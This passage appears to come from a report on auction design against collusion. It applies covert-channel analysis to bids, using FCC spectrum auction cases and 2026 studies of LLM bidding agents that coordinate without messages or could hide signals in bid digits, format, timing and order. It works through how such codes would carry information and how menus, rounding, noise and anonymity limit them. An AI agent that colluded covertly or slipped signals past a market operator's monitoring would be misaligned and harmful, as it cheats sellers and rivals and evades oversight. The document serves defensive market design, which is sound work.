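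Sharing a model could link two bidders even if nobody retrains it. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes two firms whose bidding agents run on the same model and read the same public data about each round. Because both agents process this data in the same way, their bids can be linked without any message and without either firm knowing. The paper argues that existing methods of detecting algorithmic collusion would miss this, and that a court looking for an agreement would find none. The gain may even go to the model's supplier, while both firms bid in good faith. A conspiracy would leave the same trace in the bids as one owner lawfully operating under several identities, so the paper measures how many independent decision-makers a market contains rather than trying to tell the two apart.

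*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that several LLMs agreed with each other in live trading calls, even though they received their questions separately and had no contact. Their shared errors tended to be predictions that prices would rise. The paper also cites earlier evidence from real markets that orders for shares in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after the public launch of ChatGPT. Models with similar training data can evidently make the same mistake about what something is worth, even if they come from different companies. When an operator sees several agents bid alike, the cause may be a shared misjudgement, which hiding the bids from the agents would not correct.

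## Listing the channels and measuring what each can carry

A marketplace operator decides what bidders may submit and what their rivals see, so it can work out before the market opens how much they would be able to communicate. Once agents have bid alike, it often can't tell whether they did communicate. Computer scientists have done similar accounting since the 1970s for programs that work on secret data and must not pass any of it to outsiders.

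The term "covert channels" comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). Lampson's example is a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the program cannot save files or send messages, it can hide some of the data in the bill for its services, because the program's owner gets a copy of the bill. Lampson estimates that restricting the bill's form reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating the leak takes a bigger change, such as letting the customer calculate the bill from published rates so that the program sets no part of it.

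A bid is much like that bill. The market needs it, and the bidder can choose digits that hardly affect the price. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* calls this information hiding and reserves "covert channel" for parties who are not supposed to communicate at all. Its standard example is a picture in which the two least significant bits of every pixel spell out a secret message. The change in colour is too small to notice, much as the difference between $313,000 and $313,378 was too small to matter in USWest's bid for Waterloo.

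### What bidders control and what rivals see

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US government's computer security centre, describes a channel as a variable together with the operations that change it and the operations that reveal it. For a market, this means making one list of everything a bidder can vary and another of who can see each of those things, how precisely and when. A channel exists only where something appears on both lists.

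The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry, measured in bits. One bit can answer a yes-or-no question, and *k* bits can distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities, so a free choice among M values carries at most log₂ M bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) points out that if nothing garbles the message, you can find the capacity by counting the values that can come out at the other end.

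The table applies this to the fields a bidder might control. The item and amount rows use the FCC's 1996–97 auction, and the others use invented but ordinary rules.

| Field | What the bidder can choose | Capacity | Cost of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The last three digits of a price in dollars | 9.97 bits | At most $999 |
| Item | One of 1,479 licences | 10.53 bits | Perhaps winning an unwanted licence |
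| Quantity | From 0 to 20 units | 4.39 bits | Buying too much or too little |
| Time | Any second in a half-hour round | 10.81 bits | Almost nothing |
| Cancellation | Withdraw a bid or leave it | 1 bit | Any penalty for withdrawing |
| Account name | Eight letters | 37.6 bits | Nothing |
| Text | Five keyboard characters | 32.8 bits | Nothing |

The last row shows the five-character limit that the monitor imposed on colluding sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' metal market. Even five characters are more than enough to name three of the FCC's 493 markets.

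The order in which an agent places its bids needs a separate entry. An agent that bids on *k* items one after another can do so in *k*! orders, so the order can carry log₂(*k*!) bits. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) uses the same formula for the order of an agent's web requests. Five bids can come in 120 orders and so carry 6.9 bits, even if the agent chooses the items and amounts honestly. The FCC published the time of every bid, so its bidders had this channel too.

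These capacities depend on the second list as much as the first. If the operator publishes times to the nearest five-minute interval, a half-hour round has only six distinguishable times, and the capacity falls from 10.81 bits to 2.58. If it publishes only the round number, the time within the round carries no information. An account name that only the operator sees carries no information to rivals, however long it is.

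Rivals may also see a field indirectly. Gligor describes a method for finding such cases, called the shared resource matrix. The analyst draws a table with a row for each operation and a column for each variable, and marks which operations read or change which variables. The analyst then adds indirect reads, where an operation reveals one variable that the system calculated from another.

Suppose an operator hides the amounts of all bids but posts the minimum for the next round, set 10 percent above the highest bid. The FCC used a constant 10 percent after round 126. If the highest bid is $313,378, the next minimum is $344,716. Anyone who divides that by 1.1 gets the original bid back, including the code 378 in its last three digits. Rounding the minimum to the nearest thousand dollars removes the code.

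A bidder that is outbid also learns that somebody wanted the item, or wanted to hurt that bidder, even if the operator publishes nothing else. Gligor's guide describes a similar channel in computers, where one program uses up a shared resource and another detects this when its own request fails.

LLM agents add fields that a human bidder filling in a form would not have. An agent might write the same amount as 313378, 313,378 or 313378.00, and if the operator forwards the agent's message unchanged, the choice among the three formats can carry 1.58 bits without changing the bid. The operator can prevent this by reading the value and writing the public record itself. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list wording, choice of topic, bid amounts and timing as places where agents could hide signals. They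 recommend monitoring every kind of output an agent can produce.

It helps to look for types of channel instead of individual tricks. *A Pattern-based Survey and Categorization of Network Covert Channel Techniques* (Wendzel, Zander and colleagues, 2014) sorts 109 ways of hiding data in network traffic into 11 patterns, four of which cover about 70 percent of the techniques, and argues that defences should target the patterns. The pattern behind code bids is a number with more precision than its purpose requires. An operator that restricts prices but accepts orders for any number of units leaves the same pattern open, since an agent can order 10,378 units where 10,000 would do.

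### What it costs to send a message

The FCC's long list of licences could carry slightly more information than the trailing digits of a bid, but the digits were the bigger problem because changing them cost the bidder less. A designer therefore needs to measure both a channel's capacity and what it costs the bidder to choose one value over another.

Naming one of 493 markets takes log₂ 493, or 8.95 bits. The last three digits of a bid have a thousand possible values and can carry 9.97 bits, so a single bid is enough to name any market. A bidder can produce any three-digit ending by adding at most $999 to the minimum bid. That is at most 0.32 percent of a $313,378 bid, but the added cost matters more on cheaper items. It is up to 1.6 percent of USWest's $62,378 bid for Marshalltown and would be up to 20 percent on a $5,000 item.

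If the operator replaces free choice with a menu of nine amounts, from the minimum to 1.8 times the minimum in steps of 0.1, each bid can carry up to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Two bids have only 81 possible combinations, so identifying any one of the 493 markets takes three bids, which have 729. If the bidder uses all nine amounts equally often, its average bid is 40 percent above the minimum.

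This table compares the possibilities for items with a minimum bid of $300,000:

| Amounts the bidder uses | Capacity per bid | Bids needed to name a market | Average excess over the minimum, per bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any whole number of dollars | 9.97 bits from the last three digits | 1 | $500 |
| All nine amounts on the menu | 3.17 bits | 3 | $120,000 |
| Only the two lowest on the menu | 1 bit | 9 | $15,000 |

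The menu makes the message far more expensive, but a careful bidder can reduce the cost. It needs only 493 of the 729 possible sequences, and dropping the most expensive ones lowers the average excess over the minimum from 40 to about 32 percent. The bidder can spend less by making nine bids that use only the two lowest amounts. These exceed their minimums by a total of $135,000 on average, compared with about $290,000 for the three bids in the cheapest 493 sequences. The nine bids don't require nine rounds, since the bidder can bid on nine items at once.

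A plain yes or no carries one bit and has no excess. But a bidder can still name a market if it either places the minimum bid or stays out on each of nine items, in an order its rival knows, and it never has to pay more than the minimum. Unless the rules require a bid, a bidder can also stay out when offered a menu of nine amounts, so the menu has ten options and carries 3.32 bits.

The sender pays these costs only if its bid stands. USWest, for example, paid nothing for the items in Iowa on which McLeod outbid it. If a bid has a one-in-ten chance of standing, an excess of $120,000 has an expected cost of $12,000. Jumping to 1.4 times the current minimum also costs the winner nothing extra if the contest would have pushed the price that high anyway.

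On the other hand, the sender of a punishing bid risks having to buy something it does not want at full price, and choosing a high bid from the menu raises that risk. McLeod bid $345,000 to take Waterloo back after USWest's bid of $313,378, but it might not have done so if USWest had needed to bid $450,000 to send its message. The menu therefore discourages coded threats, where the sender relies on the rival to buy the item back, more than coded messages on items the sender intends to win.

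### What capacity does not settle

Capacity is an upper bound, and real messages may carry much less. In the numerical games of Buscemi and colleagues, an agent could put up to 9.97 bits into each three-digit number. GPT-4o's entropy score in the Harmony game was 0.449, so its numbers carried at most 4.5 bits each. The receiver could extract that information only if it knew what the numbers meant.

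The sender and receiver need a shared code, such as the FCC's market numbers. Even with those, a bid's final digits could be ambiguous. Cramton and Schwartz mention that the telephone company GTE had signed its bids in earlier auctions with the digits that spell its name on a telephone keypad, which would also have been a valid market number in 1996. A code spread over three choices from a menu is harder to establish, because no public list matches 1.4, 1.0 and 1.7 times the minimum to Rochester. Bidders would have to agree on the code beforehand or learn it over many auctions. Two agents running on the same model might find the same code more easily than two unrelated agents would, but no experiment seems to have tested this.

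Small capacities also add up. Gligor notes that a channel of only 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. US guidelines of the time suggested that channels slower than this could be ignored, but Gligor objected that the acceptable rate depends on what there is to leak. In Gligor's opposite example, a channel of 10,000 bits per second would reveal less than 0.2 percent of a collection of 10,000 satellite images in an hour. Even slow channels are dangerous in auctions, because the messages are so short. At 0.1 bits per second, a bidder could name one of the FCC's markets in 90 seconds, and "stop" takes a single bit if the rival already knows what it refers to.

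Repetition doesn't always multiply capacity, however. A bidder that answers yes or no in each of 20 rounds can send 20 bits. But if the rules say that a bidder who drops out can't return, it can only choose when to leave, if at all. That gives 21 possible records, or 4.4 bits, for the whole sale.

The choice of item is harder to restrict. NorthCoast threatened NextWave by bidding on Harrisburg, and the threat would have been the same at any price. Some of the choice is unnecessary, though. According to Cramton and Schwartz, the D and E licences in each market were near-perfect substitutes, so a bidder could choose between them at almost no cost while prices were equal. A bidder could have used its choice of D or E in nine markets it wanted anyway to identify a tenth market. Those choices carry nine bits, which an operator could remove by treating the two licences as interchangeable.

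The operator could not remove the choice between Canton and Harrisburg, because the sale is meant to find out which markets each bidder wants. Tailor (2026) makes the general point in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* that an agent able to choose among M acceptable actions can still convey about log₂ M bits, even when its messages are forced into a standard format. The operator can, however, control whether rivals learn of the choice while they can still react to it.

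A market also needs some information from its bidders, but it may not need much. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011) shows that when two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a well-designed auction in which each sends one bit can achieve an expected value of 0.648, against 0.667 with unlimited communication. Most of the precision in an ordinary bid therefore mainly serves other purposes, some of them innocent. Cramton and Schwartz found 1,551 bids ending in 1 and thought most were attempts to beat a rival's bid in the same round by a dollar, so an operator that removes the final digits needs another rule for breaking ties.

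### Remove, narrow, add noise or audit

Gligor's guide groups the remedies for a known channel into eliminating it, limiting its capacity (by adding noise or delay, for example) and auditing it. Elimination is best when rivals have no honest need to see the field. An operator loses nothing by assigning account names itself or by withholding the exact second a bid arrived. Rivals in an open auction do need to know the amount of a bid, so the practical choice there is usually to limit that channel's capacity.

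Noise reduces how much a channel can carry. If random errors reverse one yes-or-no signal in ten, capacity falls from 1 bit per signal to 0.53. Some computer systems use "fuzzy time", in which the clock is slightly and randomly wrong, and Gligor reports that this slowed one system by only 5 to 6 percent. Random delays in publishing bids would work the same way and do little harm in a market that runs in slow rounds. Adding noise to published prices is a worse idea, because honest bidders would no longer know what they had to beat. Noise alone cannot close a channel. Lampson notes that as long as the sender has any effect on what the receiver sees, a suitable code can get a message through reliably, though it may take a long time.

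Auditing is meant to catch whoever uses the channel, but it leaves the channel open. Gligor warns that innocent and covert uses can look identical in the records, and that a sender can encrypt the message so that the auditor cannot read it. In the FCC's auction, 493 of the thousand possible endings were market numbers, so an alarm based on the ending alone would flag almost half of randomly chosen endings. Cramton and Schwartz also considered who had recently outbid whom, and still had hundreds of candidates to check by hand.

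Auditing somewhat limits the sender. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies to agents the established result that a hidden signal becomes harder to detect only by carrying less information. This can make the channel useless for a long secret, but a bidder with nine bits to send can send them slowly over an auction of more than 270 rounds. An operator is therefore safer reducing what the bids can carry before relying on anyone to audit them.

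## Limiting the amounts an agent may bid

The FCC stopped bidders from writing market numbers into their prices by no longer letting them type the prices. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes the change. In the FCC's first fifteen auctions, including the sale of blocks D, E and F, bidders typed each amount into a box on the screen. From Auction 16 onwards, they chose amounts from bid menus, which the FCC called click-box bidding.

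### From nine amounts to one

The first menus had nine amounts for each licence. The FCC added the minimum increment to the standing high bid to get the lowest amount, multiplied that by 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.8 to get the others, and rounded the results. For example, with a standing high bid of $400,000 and a minimum increment of 5 percent, the lowest amount is $420,000, the next two are $462,000 and $504,000, and the highest is $756,000. The highest amount is 89 percent above the standing bid, which is consistent with the usual maximum of 80 to 90 percent that Bajari and Yeo report.

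Rounding the allowed bids matters as much as limiting their number. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2025), the rulebook for a later sale, describes the agency's standard practice. The FCC rounds amounts above $10,000 to the nearest $1,000, amounts between $1,000 and $10,000 to the nearest $100, and smaller amounts to the nearest $10. Every allowed bid above $10,000 therefore ends in three zeros, so USWest could not have bid $313,378 under these rules.

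Menus also prevented typing errors. Several bidders had typed an extra zero and bid ten times what they meant to. The FCC let them withdraw such bids, but bidders could also use withdrawals to make threats at little cost, as Omnipoint did at Lancaster and Salisbury. Once bidders no longer typed their bids, they had less need to withdraw them, and from Auction 16 the FCC also limited withdrawals. In the two later nine-amount auctions that Bajari and Yeo studied, a bidder could withdraw bids in only two rounds.

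By 2008 the FCC had further reduced the number of permitted amounts. In that year's sale of licences in the 700 MHz band, bidders for a group of licences called the C block could choose from three amounts when bidding on a single licence but had only one when bidding on a package. With three amounts instead of nine, a bidder needs six bids instead of three to name one of 493 markets, and with one amount it can choose only whether to bid.

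### Threats and offers in round numbers

Menus did not end retaliation. Bajari and Yeo give an example from a 2006 auction that used nine-amount menus. T-Mobile had held the high bid on Hawaii since round 55, and a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, had held Columbia, Missouri, since round 62. Cavalier then bid on Hawaii. In round 117 T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Columbia, where it had not bid before and never bid again. Cavalier recovered Columbia in the next round and did not bid on Hawaii again. This is the same sequence as NorthCoast's attack on Harrisburg, and T-Mobile did not need any particular digits for it.

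Bidders can also make an offer without a code. In 1999 the German government sold ten blocks of mobile-telephone spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction. Each new bid had to beat the standing one by at least 10 percent. Klemperer describes how the two serious bidders, Mannesmann and T-Mobil, divided the blocks. The prices are in millions of German marks per megahertz:

| Blocks | Mannesmann, round 1 | T-Mobil, round 2 | Winner |
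|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 18.18 | 20 | T-Mobil |
| 6 to 10 | 20 | No new bid | Mannesmann |

Raising 18.18 by the required 10 percent gives 20, so Mannesmann's opening bids showed T-Mobil how each company could have five blocks at the same price. T-Mobil bid 20 on the cheaper five and did not bid on the others, and the auction ended after two rounds. A T-Mobil manager later denied any agreement but said the company had understood Mannesmann's first bid as an offer.

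Mannesmann could have made the same offer without an unusual number, by choosing from a list of permitted amounts. If the two lowest amounts on every block had been 20 and 22, Mannesmann could have bid 20 on five blocks and 22 on the other five, and T-Mobil could have raised the cheaper five to 22. If only one amount had been permitted, Mannesmann could have bid on five blocks and not on the other five. The offer only required Mannesmann to treat one half of the blocks differently from the other, and bidders must be able to do that to indicate which blocks they want.

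Selling the ten blocks as interchangeable units would remove even that choice, but two bidders could still ask for five each and end the sale at the opening price. The two-bidder example from Cramton and Schwartz ended the same way, at a price of zero. The seller's main protection against such a split is a high opening price, which guarantees some revenue however the bidders divide the goods, but the seller has to guess how high to set it. In its 2025 rules, the FCC describes the minimum opening bid as effectively a reserve price, the least the seller will accept, but warns that licences may go unsold if it is too high.

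### A round of a clock auction

In a clock auction, the operator raises the price for everyone, so bidders cannot even choose how far to raise it. The FCC used this format in Auction 113, which offered 200 licences for spectrum suitable for 5G mobile services and ended bidding on 23 June 2026. According to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), seven bidders won all 200 licences for a gross total of $3,572,889,200.

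Before each round after the first, the FCC announced a start price and a higher clock price for every licence. The clock price was initially 10 percent above the start price, but the FCC could change this to anything from 5 to 30 percent. It also capped the increase in dollars, initially at $50 million. Each bidder then said whether it still wanted the licence at the clock price. A bidder willing to pay more than the start price but less than the clock price could name the price at which it would leave. The FCC calls this an intra-round bid.

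Suppose that three companies want a licence with a start price of $200,000 and a clock price of $220,000:

| Bidder | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stay in at $220,000 | Stays |
| B | Leave if the price goes above $207,000 | Leaves, and two bidders remain |
| C | Leave if the price goes above $213,000 | Leaves, and one bidder remains |

The bidding system first processes the bids to stay. It then takes the other bids in order of how far each lies from the start price to the clock price (35 percent for B and 65 percent for C), breaking ties at random. Once C leaves, A is the only bidder, so the price stops at $213,000. The next round starts at that price, with a clock price of $235,000 ($234,300 rounded up to the next thousand). If nobody else bids on this licence before the whole auction ends, A pays $213,000.

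If A had also asked to leave, at $216,000, the system would have refused, because a licence that somebody has asked for must not go unsold. A would have remained the buyer at $213,000. The system would have kept A's request and released A if a new bidder later pushed the price above $216,000. The FCC says that this rule makes it risky to bid on a licence just to raise its price for a rival. USWest ran much the same risk of being left with unwanted licences in Iowa. A bidder can still bid up a rival's licence if it is confident that the rival will stay in.

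The rules also discouraged bidders from using silence as a signal. A bidder had to stay active on at least 95 percent of the spectrum it was eligible to bid for, measured in units based on licence size, or lose some of its right to bid later. It could not suspend this requirement or withdraw a bid.

The revenue from Auction 113 does not show whether these limits prevented collusion. In the first sale of this spectrum, which began in 2014, two companies won 197 of the same licences with bids totalling $3.4 billion, according to a filing that the FCC discusses. But they expected discounts of $859 million, and more than eleven years of inflation and industry changes separate the two sales.

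### The number that intra-round bids bring back

Intra-round bids solve a problem with clock auctions. If bidders could only accept or reject $220,000, all three companies might reject it at the same time, even though two of them would have paid $210,000. According to an FCC explanation of the format, intra-round bids stop the price from overshooting in this way, so the operator can use larger steps. However, they also let bidders choose the amount they bid again.

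Rivals do not see most of these numbers during the auction. After each round of Auction 113, the FCC published the price of each licence and how many bidders wanted it. B's $207,000 would have stayed hidden, but C's $213,000 would have become public immediately, because C's exit left only one bidder and so set the price. A bidder can therefore show its rivals a number of its choosing if its exit leaves only one bidder.

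The FCC limited these numbers to round multiples, and its rules say that this was to deter signalling through trailing digits. Below $10,000 a bidder had to use multiples of $10, from $10,000 to $100,000 multiples of $100, and above that multiples of $1,000. Because the multiple stops growing at $1,000, the choice widens again as licences become more expensive. The next table shows the choices in a 10 percent round:

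| Start price | Possible exit prices | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 51 | 5.7 bits |
| $200,000 | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| $1 million | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| $10 million | 1,001 | 10.0 bits |
| $100 million | 10,001 | 13.3 bits |

Identifying one of 200 licences takes 7.6 bits. The average licence in Auction 113 sold for almost $18 million, so a bidder could have used a single public exit price to identify any licence in the sale. At $10 million, a bidder has as much freedom as USWest had in the last three digits of its bids, but the code would be in the thousands instead of the units.

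There is no sign that anyone used the exit prices this way, and they are less convenient than code bids were. A bidder must give up a licence to send a message, and another bidder may leave at a higher price and replace its number. Rivals also do not learn who left until the auction ends. But a bidder pays nothing for a licence it gives up, so it can choose the digits almost for free. It could use them to name the licence it would like in return.

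An operator could fix this by dividing every round into the same number of steps, whatever the item's price. Ten equal steps give eleven possible exit prices, which can carry about 3.5 bits whether the item is cheap or expensive.

Auctions of several identical units give bidders more choices. The FCC's *Auction 110 Clock Phase Technical Guide* (2021) describes a sale in which one company could bid for up to four blocks in an area and drop them at different prices. In one of its examples, the price rises from $100,000 to $110,000 during a round, and a bidder with two blocks drops one at $103,000 and the other at $105,000. It may not ask for one back at $107,000. If exit prices must be whole thousands, a bidder with one block has twelve options in such a round, including staying in. A bidder with four blocks can arrange its exits in 1,365 ways, which is 10.4 bits. The operator sees every exit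 price, but while demand exceeds supply, rivals see only the total demand and the clock price.

### What coarse prices cost

When few prices are permitted, bidders with slightly different values may make the same bid, and the operator then can't tell which of them should win. According to McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie in *The Greatest Auction in History*, Paul Milgrom persuaded most of the economists advising on the FCC's first auctions that this hardly matters. He argued that the wrong bidder can win only if the two highest values are within one increment of each other. The chance of that is roughly proportional to the increment, and so is the loss when it happens, so the expected loss is proportional to the increment squared. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie put the expected loss from a 10 percent increment at about 1 percent, but this leaves out the constant of proportionality.

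The constant is easy to work out for two bidders. Suppose their values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each stays in the auction while the price is below its value, and the price rises in steps of width *d*. If both values fall within the same step, the operator picks a winner at random.

The probability that both values fall in the same step is *d*. When they do, the average difference between them is *d*/3, and the random draw picks the lower one half the time. The expected loss is therefore

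*d* × (*d*/3) × ½ = *d*²/6.

The best possible allocation always gives the item to the bidder with the higher value, and that value averages 2/3. Dividing the expected loss by 2/3 gives a proportional loss of *d*²/4. The result is the same if one bidder already holds the high bid at the bottom of the step and the other must bid the top of the step to beat it.

Reporting one of 1/*d* equally likely steps takes log₂(1/*d*) bits, so the loss can be compared directly with the capacity:

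| Step width *d* | Capacity of each report | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 6.25% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 bits | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.25% |
| 0.05 | 4.3 bits | 0.06% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.0025% |
| 0.001 | 10.0 bits | 0.000025% |

Each additional bit halves the step between allowed bids and cuts the loss to a quarter, so extra precision soon stops being useful to the market, though it remains just as useful for hidden messages. If values range from zero to $1 million, the average loss is $1,667 with steps of $100,000 and 17 cents with steps of $1,000. The last three digits of a price are therefore worth less than 17 cents on average in an honest sale.

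The loss is larger when there are more bidders, because the top two values are usually closer together. With ten bidders and *d* = 0.1, it is about 0.9 percent. The loss also depends on the range of the bidders' values, which may be much narrower than the range of possible prices. If two bidders both value an item somewhere between $900,000 and $1 million and the step is $100,000, the operator effectively picks the winner at random. Even then the average loss is only $16,667, or 1.7 percent, because the two values are so close that picking the lower one makes little difference.

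Bidders may also change their strategy when prices are coarse. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, for instance, the winner pays its own bid, so everyone bids less than their value. *The importance of being discrete* (2020) finds that when two bidders' values are spread evenly over a grid, their bids stay within half a step of what they would have bid without the grid.

Other auction formats are more sensitive to the number of permitted bid levels. *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions* (2014) simulated auctions for advertising slots with between 5 and 40 levels. In two of the three models of advertisers' values, the ranking of the auction designs stabilised after about 10 levels and their absolute results after about 20. The exception was the generalised first-price auction, in which advertisers pay what they bid. Its results varied dramatically as the number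 of levels grew. In the third model, adding levels greatly improved efficiency for every design, because the lowest permitted bid had been high enough to leave slots unsold. An operator that uses wide steps should therefore choose the lowest permitted bid separately.

### Where to put the steps

An operator limited to a certain number of steps should make them narrower at prices where the two highest values are more likely to fall close together. The expected loss from a step is proportional to that likelihood multiplied by the cube of the step's width. For a fixed number of steps, the total expected loss is smallest when each step's width is inversely proportional to the cube root of the likelihood. For example, steps should be half as wide where the two highest values are eight times as likely to be close.

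For two bidders with evenly spread values, close contests are equally likely at every price, so evenly spaced bids are best. With many bidders, the contest will probably be decided near the top of the price range, so the steps should shrink as the price rises. A fixed percentage makes them grow instead. The FCC has dealt with this by varying the percentage with bidding activity. In its 2014 sale of the spectrum that it offered again in Auction 113, it used a formula to set the minimum bid 10 to 20 percent above the standing one.

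The operator can also lose less value, without collecting more information, by offering bidders different prices. If two bidders each say yes or no to a price of 0.5 and the operator breaks ties at random, the expected value is 0.625. The design by Blumrosen and colleagues raises this to 0.648 by asking one bidder about a price of 1/3 and the other about 2/3. When both give the same answer, the operator gives the item to the bidder asked about 2/3, whose value is then higher on average. With many steps, shifting one bidder's prices by half a step reduces the loss from *d*²/6 to about *d*²/24. Bidders might object to seeing different prices, though an operator could alternate who gets which list.

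### Honest reasons to jump

A jump bid is a bid above the smallest amount the rules require. Bidders have used jumps to send messages, but an honest bidder may jump to save time. The opening price of a licence in Auction 113 could be as low as $1,000. If such a licence is worth $1 million, bidders gain little from dozens of rounds at prices everyone knows are too low.

| Rise in each round | Rounds needed from $1,000 to $1 million |
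|---|---|
| 5% | 142 |
| 10% | 73 |
| 20% | 38 |
| 30% | 27 |
| 89%, the top of the nine-amount menu above | 11 |

The table confirms the rule of thumb from McAfee and colleagues that halving the increment roughly doubles the length of the auction. It also shows that bidders lose the ability to speed up the auction when the operator removes the higher amounts from the menu. One impatient bidder choosing from nine amounts could bring the price close to its final level in a few rounds, but if only the lowest amount is left, everyone has to wait for the operator's increments.

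A jump can have other honest purposes. A bidder may want to avoid a tie with a rival who is likely to bid the minimum. Or minimum raises may skip over the most it is willing to pay, and a slightly larger raise now lets it bid that full amount. When bidders are unsure what an item is worth, a high bid from a well-informed company can also help the others revise their estimates.

An operator can't easily separate this useful information from intimidation, because the same jump bid can save time and scare off a rival. Bajari and Yeo cite a theoretical result that jump bids can soften competition, because a bidder uses them to signal how highly it values an item and rivals then give up sooner. A bidder that jumps risks paying more than it needed to, since its bid may exceed the price at which everyone else would have dropped out.

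The operator can provide most of the honest benefits in other ways. A clock auction can move quickly by using large steps, and if it allows intra-round bids, the efficiency loss depends on the spacing of the exit prices, not the size of the step. In the example above, a clock that rises 30 percent per round needs 27 rounds, and with exit prices 1 percent apart, the loss from coarse prices is negligible.

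Bidders can also give the system an instruction in advance, which the FCC calls a proxy bid. In the FCC's example, a bidder that wants a licence at a clock price of $1,000 and would pay up to $1,800 can enter the higher figure once. The system then keeps the bidder in the auction until the price reaches that figure. This saves the bidder effort but does not reduce the number of rounds. The bidder must also trust the operator with its limit, because an operator that knows the limit could use a fake bid to push the price up to it. In Auction 113, the FCC promised not to publish the instructions even after the sale.

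Waiting through extra rounds is less of a burden for LLM agents than it was for teams of executives. Rounds in the FCC's 2008 auction lasted 30 minutes, so 73 of them would take more than 36 hours. Agents could finish 73 one-minute rounds in a little over an hour. The owner still pays to run the model each time it makes a decision, so proxy instructions remain useful.

### Menus when the bidders are agents

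Menus are easy to enforce on software. The marketplace can accept only the number of an option, say from 1 to 9. It then looks up the price and writes the public record itself, so the agent has no control over digits, spacing or punctuation. Enforcement doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction to use round numbers. The agents that Buscemi and colleagues studied took their messages from the game's payoffs, but an agent limited to nine options cannot submit such a figure.

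A harder problem arises if agents trade small items many times a day. A spectrum bidder that needed six bids to name a market had to spread them over valuable licences. An agent that places 100 bids a day from a menu of three amounts can send up to 158 bits, enough to name 17 of the FCC's markets. Even if only one amount is allowed, it can send 100 bits by choosing whether to bid in each of 100 auctions. Repeated auctions with the same bidders are common outside spectrum too, and Cramton and Schwartz went on to apply their remedies to daily electricity auctions.

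Messages also cost less to send through bids on cheaper items. Suppose an agent names a market using nine bids, each at one of the two lowest menu amounts. Together, those bids would exceed the minimum by an average of $135,000 on $300,000 items, but only $2.25 on $5 items. Two agents that compete for both kinds of item could use their bids on the $5 items to divide up the $300,000 items.

An operator can offer only one price on cheap items. The efficiency loss is a percentage of the item's value, so even a 6 percent loss on a $5 item is only 30 cents. Agents can still choose whether to bid, so if the operator publishes every small trade separately, patient agents can use those choices to send a hidden message over many trades.

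Wide price steps have a further drawback in markets where sellers post prices, because they can make collusion without messages more stable. Suppose that *n* sellers keep their price at a margin *m* above cost and share the sales equally. One of them can undercut the others by the smallest permitted step, *s*, and take all the sales in that round at a margin of *m* − *s*, after which competition drives the price down to cost. As before, let a seller value income in the next round at δ times the same income today. Keeping the high price is then at least as profitable as undercutting when

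δ ≥ 1 − 1/(*n*(1 − *s*/*m*)).

Take two sellers with costs of $80 and a price of $95, so that the margin is $15:

| Smallest price cut | δ needed to keep the price at $95 |
|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.50 |
| $1 | 0.46 |
| $5 | 0.25 |
| $7.50 | 0 |

When the smallest allowed price cut is half the profit margin, neither seller has a reason to undercut the other even once, since it would sell twice as much at half the profit per unit. Fish and colleagues found in experiments that LLM agents can reach high prices without exchanging messages, so an operator could stop agents from hiding messages in the digits of their bids and still end up with higher prices.

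The step between allowed bids should therefore be large enough to remove digits that bidders don't need, but small compared with the margin they compete over. In Agrawal and colleagues' metal market, a lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer. Prices in cents gave each agent 2,001 choices in that range, or 11 bits. Whole dollars would leave 21 choices, or 4.4 bits, and a seller would still have almost as much reason to undercut its rivals. Steps of $5 would leave 5 choices, or 2.3 bits, but two sellers colluding to keep the price at $95 would need only half as much patience.

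## Hiding who placed each bid

T-Mobile could punish Cavalier Wireless in 2006 only because both companies could see who had placed each bid. T-Mobile had to know who had outbid it in Hawaii and what else that company wanted. Cavalier had to know that T-Mobile was bidding against it in Columbia, or it would have had no reason to connect that bid with Hawaii. Anonymous bidding hides this information from rivals until the auction ends, even if the operator still publishes every amount.

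A threat works when a rival expects to lose more from the punishment than it would gain by competing. NextWave, for example, paid an extra $256,000 to recover Harrisburg after NorthCoast's attack. Suppose NorthCoast had not known which of ten companies was bidding against it in Canton and had picked one at random to punish. NextWave's expected loss would have been a tenth as much, $25,600, while NorthCoast would have run the same risk of winning a licence it did not want. Nine times out of ten, NorthCoast would have punished a company that had not bid against it and could not tell what the bid meant.

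Anonymity offers no protection when there are only two bidders, since each knows that any bid it did not place came from the other. Mannesmann and T-Mobil would have understood each other in 1999 without names. Anonymity also does not stop bidders from independently choosing to bid for less. In Cramton and Schwartz's example of a clock auction that ends at a price of zero, neither bidder needs to know who the other is.

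### From a competition test to a fixed rule

In February 2006 the FCC proposed to keep bidders' names secret in that summer's sale of licences for advanced wireless services (AWS-1). According to RCR Wireless News' *FCC wrestles with auction rules in advance of June 29 start date* (2006), it planned to publish only the winning amounts while bidding was under way. Reuters, which had reported earlier auctions round by round, objected that the FCC was relying on theory instead of actual collusion. The FCC did have examples of collusion, such as the bids on Rochester and Lubbock, but those bidders had signalled with the digits of their bids, and bidders now had to choose amounts from a menu.

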